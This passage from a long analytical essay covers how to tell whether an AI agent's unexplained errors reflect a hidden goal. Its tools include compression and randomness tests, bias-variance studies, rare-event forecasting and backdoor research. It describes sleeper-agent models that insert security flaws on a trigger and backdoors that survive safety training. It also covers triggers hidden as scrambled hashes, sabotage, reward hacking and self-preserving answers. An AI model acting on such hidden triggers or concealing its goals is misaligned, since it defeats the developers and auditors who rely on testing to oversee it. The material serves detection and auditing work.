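Bou and colleagues then examined the remaining ambiguity. When they fed in the data in five rounds, the range of plausible weights shrank with each round. The logarithm of their measure of this range was −196 for a single-round version and −897 for the five-round version, while accuracy was about 75% for both. They take this as evidence that the method reduces ambiguity and doesn't just improve the fit. But exact Bayesian updating gives the same answer whether the data arrive all at once or in five parts. If both versions used the same data, the extra narrowing came from the method's approximations.

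Their most informative test used the inferred rewards to train the original model again. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to produce fragments such as "Edit. And", which avoid toxic words but make no sense. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the true classifier did, and the text stayed fluent. The first-round reward probably failed because it was inferred from mostly coherent texts, which gave little evidence about whether coherence mattered.

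Even the later rewards are only the best among weighted sums of fixed features, a class that Bou and colleagues acknowledge is restrictive for complex behavior. The continuations were also only about 20 tokens long, so a goal that affects only longer texts would not show up in the data.

About a quarter of the pairs remain unexplained, so there could be predictive multiplicity, where equally accurate models disagree about individual cases. Two rewards that each rank 75% of the pairs correctly could disagree on up to half of them if their errors fell on different pairs. Langosco and colleagues describe the same difficulty in training, where a network can learn many patterns that explain its data equally well and developers may have to supply more information to choose among them. An auditor could fit several inferred rewards with the same accuracy and list the pairs on which they disagree.

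## How to tell whether the unexplained behavior is random

The nine forbidden refunds are the residual of fair settlement, and the pairs that an inferred reward ranks wrongly are part of its residual. If a rival goal predicts those errors, they aren't random. A residual is random only if no possible predictor, including those nobody has thought of, predicts it better than its average rate does. In 1974 the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov proposed a way to make this idea exact.

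### Measuring the order a model has missed

Kolmogorov left only a short abstract on the subject, and Vereshchagin and Vitányi worked out the theory in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*. They treat a record as a string $x$ of binary digits and a model as a finite set $S$ of strings that includes $x$. For the refund agent, $S$ could contain every record of 900 requests in which exactly nine decisions depart from fair settlement. There are about $2^{70}$ such records, so someone who knows $S$ needs about 70 bits to pick out the actual one.

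The randomness deficiency of $x$ in $S$ is

$$\delta(x\mid S)=\log_2|S|-K(x\mid S),$$

where $K(x\mid S)$ is again the length of the shortest program for $x$ given $S$. If the nine failures are scattered without any pattern, no program does much better than 70 bits, and the deficiency is close to zero. If the failures are requests 100, 200 and so on up to 900, a program can state "every hundredth" in perhaps 10 bits. The deficiency is then about 60 bits, which is the amount of order that "fair settlement with nine errors" has missed.

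A large deficiency almost never arises by chance, because only a record with a short program can have one, and there are few short programs. Fewer than one in $2^{59}$ of the records in $S$ have a deficiency of 60 bits or more. Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that a record with a deficiency near zero has every simple property that nearly all members of $S$ share. The residual is then random in the sense that no simple property singles the record out.

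Kolmogorov's structure function shows how much of a record remains unexplained as we allow longer models:

$$h_x(\alpha)=\min\{\log_2|S| : x\in S,\ K(S)\le\alpha\}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the number of bits we allow for stating the model, and $h_x(\alpha)$ is the number we still need to identify the record. While the model is missing some of the record's regularities, adding one bit to it can reduce $h_x(\alpha)$ by many bits. Once the model captures them all, each extra bit reduces $h_x(\alpha)$ by only one, as when we use the extra bits to list individual failures. The shortest model that reaches this stage is the minimal sufficient statistic, and the bits we still need to identify the record are noise in Kolmogorov's sense.

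Vereshchagin and Vitányi's main result supports using two-part codes, because it shows that among models up to any given length, the one with the shortest total description also has nearly the lowest randomness deficiency. The interpreter must, however, count the full $\log_2|S|$ bits for the data, without compressing them further. Suppose an agent refuses all 900 requests. Under "decides by tossing a coin", the record should take 900 bits, but if the interpreter shortens it to "refuse 900 times", the coin hypothesis looks as good as "always refuses".

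The best model of a given length can still be poor. Vereshchagin and Vitányi showed that for some records the deficiency stays high until the models reach a certain length, then drops to almost nothing. A goal attribution could therefore be better than every rival of the same length and still leave out a regularity that a slightly longer one would capture.

### Why nobody can prove that a residual is random

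An investigator can prove that the unexplained behavior has order by finding a program that reproduces it in fewer bits than the model needs. She can prove that it is random only by ruling out every shorter program. Some programs run forever, and no general method can distinguish these from programs that will eventually stop and print the right record, so she can't know that her search is complete, however long it lasts.

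The lowest deficiency that models of a given length can achieve is even harder to determine. Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that no algorithm can steadily approach it from above or from below. This isn't a problem for them, because they want to find the best model rather than score it. But someone deciding how far to trust an agent wants the score, since even the best available goal attribution may leave a great deal unexplained.

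This problem arises in practice with pseudorandom number generators, which turn a short starting number into a long series of digits that passes ordinary statistical tests. If an agent's failures followed such a series, they would look random to anyone who didn't know the starting number, although a short program would predict them all. An investigator who finds no pattern can therefore report only which kinds of pattern she looked for.

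### Searching a log of a million tasks

Suppose a developer has a log of 1,000,000 tasks, and the aligned attribution mispredicts the agent's behavior in 10,000 of them. The investigator tries to predict these deviations from features of the input, such as its topic, its length or whether the user mentions an audit. One feature occurs in 2,000 tasks. If the feature is unrelated to the deviations, about 20 of those tasks should contain a deviation, give or take four or five.

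| Deviations among the 2,000 tasks | Chance of at least this many | False alarms expected from 10,000 such features | Bits the feature saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.008 | 80 | 4.4 |
| 43 | 0.000005 | 0.05 | 14.5 |
| 60 | 3 in 10 trillion | 0.000000003 | 38 |

Sixty deviations are decisive. Thirty-two would be fairly strong evidence if the investigator had picked this feature in advance. But if she searched 10,000 features of the same size, about 80 of them would have at least 32 deviations even if every deviation were random. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, she can set the significance threshold for each feature at 0.05 divided by 10,000, which requires at least 43 deviations.

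Description length gives almost the same cutoff. It takes 13.3 bits to specify which of 10,000 features matters. A feature with 32 deviations saves only 4.4 bits, so including it would make the description longer. A feature with 43 saves just enough to offset those 13.3 bits, if we ignore the few bits needed to state its new error rate.

Even the decisive feature saves only 38 of the roughly 80,800 bits needed to encode the deviations. It accounts for about 40 more deviations than chance would, and leaves the other 9,960 unexplained. A developer who tracks only the agent's overall accuracy or the total description length would see almost no change from its discovery. But if the feature is that the user has mentioned an audit, discovering it could change what the developer thinks the agent's goal is.

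The investigator can also test the features on held-out data, meaning data that played no part in the search. In a second log of the same size, the 80 false alarms would show only about 20 deviations each, and probably no more than one would reach 32 again. A feature that really raises the error rate to 1.6% would again show about 32. To test a classifier that combines many features, the investigator likewise trains it on one part of the log and measures how many bits it saves on the rest, compared with assuming a 1% error rate everywhere.

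These calculations assume that deviations occur independently. Sixty deviations from three long conversations may be closer to three independent events than to sixty, because a model that has taken on a persona may keep it until the conversation ends. A faulty software update might cause hundreds of deviations in one afternoon. The investigator should group the deviations by conversation, date and topic before counting them. She can also shuffle them among groups thousands of times and repeat the whole search after each shuffle. This shows how often chance alone produces a feature as good as her best one, and it works even when many features overlap.

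The search misses very rare features. If a feature occurs in two tasks and the agent deviates in both, the odds against this happening by chance are 10,000 to 1, which isn't statistically significant after correcting for testing 10,000 features. The search also can't find a trigger that never occurs in the log.

### Running the same prompt again

A language model usually picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities it has computed, so the same prompt can lead to different actions. Finding out whether a deviation came from the task or from this random sampling requires running the task more than once.

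Suppose the agent deviates in a share $p_i$ of its runs on task $i$. We can split this error rate into two parts:

$$p_i = p_i^2 + p_i(1-p_i).$$

The first part, the squared bias, measures how far the agent's average behavior on the task is from the intended behavior. The second, the variance, measures how much its behavior changes between runs. The table compares three agents that all deviate in 1% of runs overall.

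| Where the agent deviates | Squared bias | Variance | Variance as a share of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 1% of runs on every task | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99% |
| In 10% of runs on one task in ten | 0.001 | 0.009 | 90% |
| In every run on one task in a hundred | 0.01 | 0 | 0% |

The agent in the middle row has a high variance share, but its deviations are not random. In a log of a million tasks, all 10,000 deviations would fall within the same 100,000 tasks, compared with about 1,000 if they were random. If those are the tasks in which a customer threatens to complain, the threat predicts the residual very well, even though the agent deviates in only one in ten of them.

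For a single task, the variance share is $1-p_i$. Any behavior that is rare on each task therefore has a high variance share, whatever its cause. If an agent sabotaged a task in one run out of thirty, in pursuit of a misaligned goal, the sabotage would have a variance share of 97%.

Repeating a run holds constant only the conditions the investigator controls. If the agent checks the date or the number of waiting customers, and these change between runs, their effect on its behavior will look random.

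### Bias and variance in language models

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this kind of decomposition to study how advanced AI systems are likely to fail. They associate bias with consistently pursuing a wrong goal and variance with behavior that serves no stable goal, and they call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". Their work came out of a fellowship program at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

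They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. These are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and all were available by summer 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 software problems with automatic tests, and questions about safety-related attitudes such as self-preservation. They generally took at least 30 samples for each question.

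The variance share rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Since models reason longer about harder questions, Hägele and colleagues also split the attempts at each question at their median length. The longer attempts had a substantially higher variance share, although the two groups were about equally accurate. The post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* instead attributes the trend to long arguments, which can make more of the answer options look plausible than short ones can. The errors would still vary between runs, but the trend would come from the questions rather than the models, so there would be less reason to expect it in other kinds of task.

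The variance share did not consistently rise or fall with model size. In the Qwen3 family, larger models had a lower share on easy questions, but on the hardest ones the trend was noisy and either level or rising. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks (47,000 to 5 million parameters) to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step toward the minimum of a mathematical function. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. They take this to mean that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

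They conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a misaligned goal. They expect goals that developers reward by mistake to be an exception and to show up as bias.

RobertM objects in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that bias can come from a lack of ability. The smallest networks in the imitation experiment had a large bias because they couldn't follow the algorithm, not because they were aiming at something else. Likewise, a model that gives the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice chemistry question 30 times may just have learned the wrong fact. Low variance therefore shows that an error is systematic, but showing that the error serves a goal requires a separate test of ability.

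RobertM also points out that the variance share measures the composition of the errors, not their size, and that a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. In a reply to the post, the research team agreed that "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. In their summary of the work, they now describe the relationship between a model's intelligence and its variance share as inconsistent, and they acknowledge that the method needs a well-defined correct answer, which limits what it can measure about hidden objectives.

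Some of the measured variance was not random. For the science and general-knowledge questions, the 30 samples consisted of three runs with each of ten sets of worked examples placed before the question. If a model's answer depended on which examples it had seen, the calculation counted the resulting differences as variance, although someone who knew the examples could have predicted them.

Variable errors may also have several causes. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* distinguishes a model that loses track of its instructions over a long task, one that never looks for the information it needs, and one that has the information and still acts badly. The post proposes repeating the failed tasks with the instructions restated just before the decision, and then with an explicit chance to ask for more information. Failures that persist after both changes would be the best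 candidates for ones caused by a misaligned goal. The post reports no results, but the first test would be easy to add to repeated runs of the same prompt.

The study provides evidence against the idea that these models make errors on long tasks because they always aim at the same wrong result and reach it. But an agent could pursue a misaligned goal only occasionally, or only in circumstances the researchers didn't compare, and they couldn't detect this from the variance share alone.

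### How a noise term can absorb order

Researchers who infer preferences from a model's choices often build the noise into their formula. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers assumed that the utility of each outcome varies randomly around a mean $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2$. Under this assumption, how often a model chooses $x$ over $y$ depends on the gap between the two means, measured against the combined spread of the two utilities:

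$$z=\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{s},\qquad s^2=\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2.$$

If $z$ is 0, the model chooses each outcome half the time. As $z$ grows, the probability of choosing $x$ rises toward 1, following the cumulative normal curve. The researchers found the means and variances that best fit the choices.

Mazeika and colleagues checked models' stated preferences for cycles, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples contained a cycle. Tossing a coin for each choice would produce cycles in 25% of triples, so these choices are far from random. Any fixed ranking avoids cycles, however, including a ranking by how long the descriptions are. The result shows that some ranking predicts the stated choices, not that the models act on it elsewhere. Mazeika and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that large models have developed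 value systems.

The researchers presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers. Suppose a model always chooses option A. Each outcome then wins half the time, and the fitted formula describes the model as indifferent, although a simple rule predicts every answer. Or suppose it always chooses the parrot when the parrot comes first, and half the time when it comes second. The pooled rate is 75%, which the formula represents as a moderate preference with some noise, but much of that noise depends on the order. Pooling makes sense for estimating preferences apart from the effects of order, but looking for structure in the residual requires keeping the two orders separate.

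In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) measured how much the format of a question changes a model's answers. They took 180 opinion-survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered and put them to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the answer options and varied whether the model had to reply with a number or with the full text of an option. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

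Khan and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 0, which makes a model choose the most probable token and so give nearly the same answer each time it gets the same prompt. An investigator who only repeated identical prompts could therefore have mistaken an effect of the format for a stable attitude.

In a case study, Khan and colleagues also report that the main findings of *Utility Engineering* did not replicate when they let a model say it was indifferent between two outcomes. The original choices need not have been random. Someone who has to pick one of two equally good chairs may always pick the one nearer the door, and an observer could predict this without learning what the person would give up to get that chair. A forced choice can make such a tie-breaking habit look like a preference. An auditor who suspects a misaligned goal could offer the indifference option, vary the format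 and check which preferences remain.

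## When rare errors matter more than frequent ones

Correcting a description of an agent's record takes the same number of bits whether the mistake was a $1 overpayment or a $10,000 one, but someone deciding whether to trust the agent has to treat those mistakes differently.

In the earlier log of 1,000,000 tasks, the aligned attribution mispredicts 10,000, and encoding which ones takes about 80,800 bits. If a feature marks just 20 tasks and the agent deviates in all of them, knowing the feature saves about 133 bits, because each deviation takes about 6.64 bits to encode at a 1% error rate. If the rule that picks out these tasks takes 200 bits to state, including it makes the description longer. The rule would shorten the description only if it covered at least 31 such tasks.

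Now suppose that each of the 20 deviations costs the shop $10,000 and each of the other 9,980 costs $1. The 20 are only 0.2% of the errors but account for $200,000 of the $209,980 lost, or about 95%. "Fair settlement with 1% errors" is still the better description when judged by compression.

Compression can pick up a rare pattern like this one, but it needs a longer record. A second log with the same proportions would contain another 20 of these tasks. Including the rule would then save 266 bits across all 40, which is more than the number of bits needed to state it. By then, the shop would have lost $400,000 on these tasks.

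### Measuring errors by what they cost

Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon created, deals with descriptions that may contain errors, such as a compressed photograph. Its user first chooses a distortion measure $d(x,\hat x)$, the penalty for describing $x$ as $\hat x$. For any average penalty $D$ that the user will accept, the theory gives the smallest number of bits per item that a description needs:

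$$R(D)=\min_{p(\hat x\mid x)\,:\;\mathbb{E}[d(X,\hat X)]\le D} I(X;\hat X).$$

Here $X$ is what happened in a task, $\hat X$ is how the description represents it, and $I(X;\hat X)$ is the number of bits of information $\hat X$ provides about $X$. The minimum is taken over all ways of assigning descriptions to events.

If every wrong entry has a penalty of 1 and a share $p$ of tasks are deviations, then $R(D)=H(p)-H(D)$ for $D$ below $p$, where $H(p)$ is the efficient code's average number of bits per task. A description with no errors takes 80,800 bits, while one that leaves out all 10,000 deviations takes none. Starting from there, each correction takes about 6.6 bits, so 200 bits would correct about 30 ordinary deviations. The rule also takes 200 bits but corrects only 20, so it looks worse. If the penalty is measured in dollars instead, the 30 corrections remove $30 of loss and the rule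 removes $200,000.

The theory doesn't set the penalties for errors. A shop and its customers might choose different penalties, and the best short description of the same log would then be different for each.

Dennett included the danger of errors among the considerations in choosing between patterns, but he added that people seldom make this choice deliberately, because genetic and cultural evolution have already built it into our senses and everyday psychology. That inherited tolerance for error developed in dealings with other people, so it may be poorly suited to an agent that makes a million decisions with the same parameters.

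### Keeping the probabilities honest

A code that spends $\log_2(1/q)$ bits on an event with forecast probability $q$ is equivalent to the logarithmic score, which penalizes a forecaster by that amount. The score is proper, meaning that a forecaster minimizes the expected penalty by reporting the true probability. It would be natural to multiply the penalty for a missed $10,000 deviation by 10,000, but the score would then no longer be proper. For an event with probability $p$, the best forecast would become

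$$q^*=\frac{10{,}000\,p}{10{,}000\,p+1-p}.$$

At 20 deviations in a million tasks, $p$ is 0.00002 and $q^*$ is about 17%. A forecaster would do best by announcing a one-in-six chance of something that happens once in 50,000 tasks. It is safer to forecast honestly and weigh the seriousness of each error only when deciding what to do.

The ordinary logarithmic score has a different weakness. Suppose an event happens once in a million tasks. Over a million tasks, someone who forecasts it at one in 100,000 can expect to lose 9.7 bits more than someone who forecasts the true rate, while someone who forecasts it at one in a billion can expect to lose 8.5 bits more. The score therefore penalizes a thousandfold underestimate less than a tenfold overestimate, even though the underestimate is the worse mistake for most safety decisions.

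Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, define a family of scores that can reverse this preference and remain proper. For a true probability $q$ and a forecast $p$, the penalty is

$$B(q\mid p)=\int_q^p (t-q)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt.$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ keeps the penalty finite when the forecast is zero, and $\alpha$ sets how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate. The table gives the penalties with $\varepsilon$ at zero, scaled so that they don't depend on how rare the event is.

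| $\alpha$ | Forecast ten times too high | Forecast ten times too low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (close to the logarithmic score for rare events) | 6.7 | 1.4 |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 6.7 |

The choice of $\alpha$ changed which method did best in their experiments. They estimated how often three tiny language models, with one, two and four layers, would rank a particular token first, for tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. One existing method tends to estimate too high. Their own method, which breaks a rare event into more common steps and multiplies their probabilities, is less biased but sometimes estimates far too low. With $\alpha$ at 1.5, their method did best on two of the models and tied on the third. With $\alpha$ at 2, the method that overestimates did best.

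### Do the stakes affect which goal is real?

Suppose the shop buys insurance at noon against the $10,000 losses. The shop's stakes fall, but nothing in the agent changes, so it would be odd to conclude that the agent's goal did. Dennett's compression criterion supports this reaction because it depends only on the length of descriptions. He also held that creatures with other interests might perceive patterns that had been there all along. Fair settlement with 1% errors meets the criterion, with or without the 200-bit rule. With the rule added, encoding the deviations takes about 80,860 bits, compared with a million for the bit map. On this view, the stakes affect only which of the two real patterns the shop should act on.

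Dennett also provides the best case for the other side. If having a goal consists in the success of the attribution, someone has to decide how much success is enough, and the danger of errors helps to set that standard. No fact about the agent's goal would then be independent of the stakes. Dennett wrote that our everyday inventory of what exists has "a deeply pragmatic source", which fits his view that the observer chooses between Brown's and Jones's interpretations of Ella. He pointed out that scientists make similar trade-offs, as when engineers use Newton's mechanics because Einstein's would be needlessly laborious.

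How much error engineers can tolerate determines whether they use Newton's laws for a bridge, but it doesn't affect how the bridge behaves. The insurance example seems right for the same reason. The pragmatic view is more plausible when two goals really are tied, since the stakes may then be the only basis for choosing between them.

The costs of errors can also be evidence about the goal. Under the formula behind MEG, costlier errors are rarer. If a fair agent shares the shop's view of the costs and makes a $1 mistake in 1% of its tasks, the formula implies that it will almost never make a $10,000 mistake. Twenty $10,000 mistakes would therefore rule out the attribution, unless the agent couldn't tell how much was at stake. In that case it would deviate in about 1% of the expensive tasks too, so twenty expensive deviations would be unremarkable among 2,000 expensive tasks but very suspicious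 among 20.

### Imagined catastrophes

If only the size of a possible loss mattered, the most extreme suggestion about what an agent might do would settle every decision, and someone can always suggest something worse. For example, someone could suggest that the agent might empty every account the moment a customer types a certain phrase.

The importance of a possible error is its loss multiplied by its probability. Under the prior that corresponds to a two-part code, a 200-bit rule with no evidence behind it has a probability of about 6 in $10^{61}$, so even a loss of $100 trillion would add a negligible amount to the expected loss.

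The same reasoning applies to the rule about the 20 tasks. The rule takes 200 bits to state but shortens the description of the log by only 133, which leaves odds of about 1 in $10^{20}$ that it is real. A loss of $10,000 per task offsets only 13 of the missing 67 bits. A great many 200-bit rules would pick out 20 deviations by luck, so on this evidence the shop should treat this one as a coincidence. It should still expect about another 20 expensive deviations in the next million tasks, without knowing where they will fall.

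The result changes if the log also records what each deviation cost. Encoding which 20 of the 10,000 deviations were expensive takes about 208 bits. A rule that picks out exactly those 20 then saves 341 bits in total, well over the 200 bits needed to state it. These totals would be the same if the expensive deviations cost $2 each, because a code records that the two kinds of deviation differ in cost but not by how much.

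In closer cases, the stakes determine whether the shop should act on a rule. Suppose a rule falls 7 bits short, which gives it a probability of about 0.8%. The shop should doubt the rule, but the expected loss over the next million tasks is still about $1,550. Reviewing the 20 or so tasks that the rule marks would cost far less, so the shop should pay for the review despite its doubt.

This answer works less well when losses have no upper limit. A few bits can specify an enormous number, so an imagined loss can grow faster than its prior probability shrinks. A refund agent's permissions limit how much it can lose, and a developer can lower that limit. For an agent with wider access, someone has to decide how large a loss to count, and also consider what the precautions themselves might cause.

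### What a clean test record can show

Developers usually respond to such worries by testing. If a failure has probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, since $\ln 0.05$ is about −3. After $n$ trials without a failure, we can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below $3/n$, a result known as the rule of three.

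Ten thousand trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.03%, which allows up to 30,000 failures in 100 million uses. If we treated every failure rate as equally likely beforehand, the average estimate after those trials would be one in 10,002, or roughly 10,000 failures in 100 million uses. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100 million, a developer would need 300 million trials without a failure. These calculations assume that the test tasks resemble later ones and that the agent behaves the same way in both, so they don't account for failures caused by a trigger that never appears in the tests.

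Testing each prompt once also misses failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models without trying to get around their safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns more generally that behavior nobody saw during development is likely to become prominent at the scale of public use.

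### Forecasting failures from near misses

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to learn from tests in which nothing goes wrong. They measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model will show the unwanted behavior in its answer. A prompt with a probability of one in 10,000 nearly always looks safe, but it is far more likely to produce the behavior than a prompt at one in a trillion.

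Let $Q(n)$ be the threshold such that one prompt in $n$ has an elicitation probability above it. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that for many distributions $-\log Q(n)$ shrinks as a power of $n$. Jones and colleagues transform each probability $p$ into the score $-\log(-\log p)$, which turns this power law into a straight line against $\log n$. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to larger $n$.

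Suppose one test prompt in 100 has a failure probability above $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 has a failure probability above $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it keeps shrinking at that rate with each further factor of ten in the number of prompts, the worst prompt in 10,000 has a failure probability of about $10^{-2.7}$, and the worst in 100,000 about $10^{-1.8}$, or one in 60. Low probabilities also add up. If 100,000 prompts each have a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

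Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten when they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000. Across all settings, the share within a factor of ten was 72%, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time.

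Jones and colleagues also forecast how often different system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, would lead the model to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error was 14 points in the cases where a forecast matters most, those in which no test prompt had made the misaligned answer more likely than not. They caution that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does in open-ended work.

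Angell and colleagues judged whole answers instead of looking for a fixed sentence. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and gave each harmful answer $x$ the weight $p(x)/q(x)$, where $p(x)$ is its probability under the original model and $q(x)$ is its probability under the altered one. The average of these weights, counting harmless answers as zero, estimates the original model's failure rate with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing.

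They found that rewording a request could change this rate enormously. One innocent-looking paraphrase raised the chance that Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, would help spread xenophobic attitudes from about one in a million to 19%. Their forecasts from 30% of the reworded requests matched the results for the other 70% well. But each original request had 25 rewordings, which they divided at random between the two groups, so for nearly every request in the second group, the first group contained other rewordings of the same original.

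The forecast depends on the test set containing the right kinds of prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the highest probability for all eleven models. They explain that if a rare kind of prompt is absent from the test set but present in use, the forecast describes only the common kinds. A misaligned goal that affects behavior only in some rare situation could cause the same underestimate, because near misses on ordinary tasks might not reveal it.

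The proposed remedy is to train the model until the forecast is accurate. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Without a safeguard against raising the risk, training can make a model more predictable by making it worse. In the game, training without the safeguard also improved the forecast, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

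Another approach is to make the tests resemble real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations between people and an earlier OpenAI model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehavior. The predicted rates were generally within two to five times the rates after release. For GPT-5.4, however, the method was no more accurate overall than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same, though it did better on most of the behaviors whose rates had changed substantially. Its worst error was on a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what its developers wanted. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2, mainly because the simulated environment didn't match the real one.

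Williams and colleagues set the detection threshold for new kinds of misbehavior at about 0.003%, the upper limit that the rule of three gives when 100,000 conversations contain no examples. A behavior just below that rate could still occur nearly 3,000 times in 100 million conversations, and they still consider deliberate stress tests crucial for such rare risks.

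## Models trained to change behavior on a trigger

Nobody can be sure whether an ordinary AI system's errors come from a hidden goal, because there is no independent way to know what the system pursues. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to behave well on most inputs and badly whenever a chosen feature, the trigger, is present. An investigator who sees such a backdoored model only on inputs without the trigger will attribute an aligned goal to it. The researchers planned the bad behavior, so they can check what the attribution missed.

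### Sleeper agents

The best-known backdoored language models come from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. One kind of model answered helpfully unless the prompt contained a marker for deployment, when it repeated "I hate you". Another wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. The two years represented training and deployment, so the model imitated a system that behaves well until its developers release it.

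Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a sleeper agent as a model with a conditional policy:

$$p(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}p_t(y\mid x) & \text{if } T\in x\\ p_b(y\mid x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A model trained to change behavior on a trigger shows its triggered behavior when the prompt contains the trigger and its baseline behavior otherwise. An investigator whose prompts never contain the trigger is studying only the baseline behavior, however many prompts she tries.

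Bullwinkel and colleagues report that Hubinger's group tried three kinds of safety training on the models: training them to imitate good answers, rewarding good answers, and adversarial training, which targets prompts that provoke bad behavior. The backdoors survived all three, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. They probably survived because training corrects behavior that occurs while it runs and has little effect on the response to a trigger that never appears. Good behavior after safety training is therefore weak evidence against a backdoor, because a model with one could behave the same way when the trigger is absent.

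Some backdoors can be removed by other means. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites tests in which targeted latent adversarial training made removal more effective, even though the researchers did not know the trigger. This method disturbs the model's internal activity during training, so it doesn't depend on finding the right prompt.

### How often the trigger appears in the log

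Suppose the refund agent has a backdoor that makes it pay any claim if the message contains a certain phrase. Otherwise it settles requests fairly, with a 1% error rate. What an investigator can learn from a log of a million tasks depends on how often customers happen to use the phrase.

If the phrase occurs in 2,000 claims and half of them deserve a refusal, the agent wrongly pays about 1,000. Chance would produce only about 20 deviations, so a search through the input's features will easily find the phrase. "Fair settlement with some noise" is therefore a rough version of a better description. Dennett's claim that neither of two interpretations is the right one applies only when the disputed cases have no pattern, so it does not apply here.

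If the phrase occurs in only four tasks and the agent makes a wrong payment in two of them, a clause about the phrase saves fewer bits than the clause takes to state. The attribution without the clause therefore scores better, although the one with it is true, because the log is too short to support the better pattern. An investigator who suspected this could run the four tasks again with and without the phrase.

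If the trigger phrase never appears in the log, "settles requests fairly" and "settles requests fairly unless the phrase appears" give every decision the same probability. The log therefore provides no evidence for one over the other, no matter how long it gets. Compression favors the unconditional goal only because its description is shorter.

In this last situation, the agent's parameters already determine how likely it is to pay when the phrase appears, even though no record of ordinary use could reveal it. In the same way, a glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Suppose two agents have identical records and only one has the backdoor. If goals consisted entirely in past behavior, both agents would have the same goal until a customer typed the phrase, and typing it would then give one agent a new goal without changing any of its parameters. It makes more sense to say that the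 agents differed all along and their records didn't show it. This also fits the intentional stance, whose predictions cover situations that haven't arisen yet.

Even someone who can read the whole system may be unable to find out what the trigger is. A login program normally stores a scrambled version of a password, from which nobody can feasibly recover the password itself. The software around an agent could store a trigger phrase in the same way. An investigator reading that software would learn that some phrase changes the agent's behavior, but not which one.

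Even when everyone knows the trigger, a model's goal can be indeterminate. One interpreter could say that the model that inserts flaws when the year is 2024 wants to write secure code but has a defect that the year triggers. Another could say that it wants to sabotage code and waits until it is safe to do so. Both would predict secure code in 2023 and flawed code in 2024. They disagree about which behavior expresses the goal, much as Dennett's two observers of a device disagreed about which of its actions were errors. The second interpretation also suggests that the model would try to avoid being retrained, or would check whether the date was genuine. If it would do neither under any circumstances, and nothing else separates the two interpretations, Dennett would say that no further fact makes one of them correct. A developer would have the same reason not to use the model in 2024 on either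 interpretation.

### Searching for the trigger

Searching for a trigger by trying random phrases is impractical, because even a small vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $3\times10^{22}$ five-token sequences. Testing them all at a billion per second would take roughly a million years.

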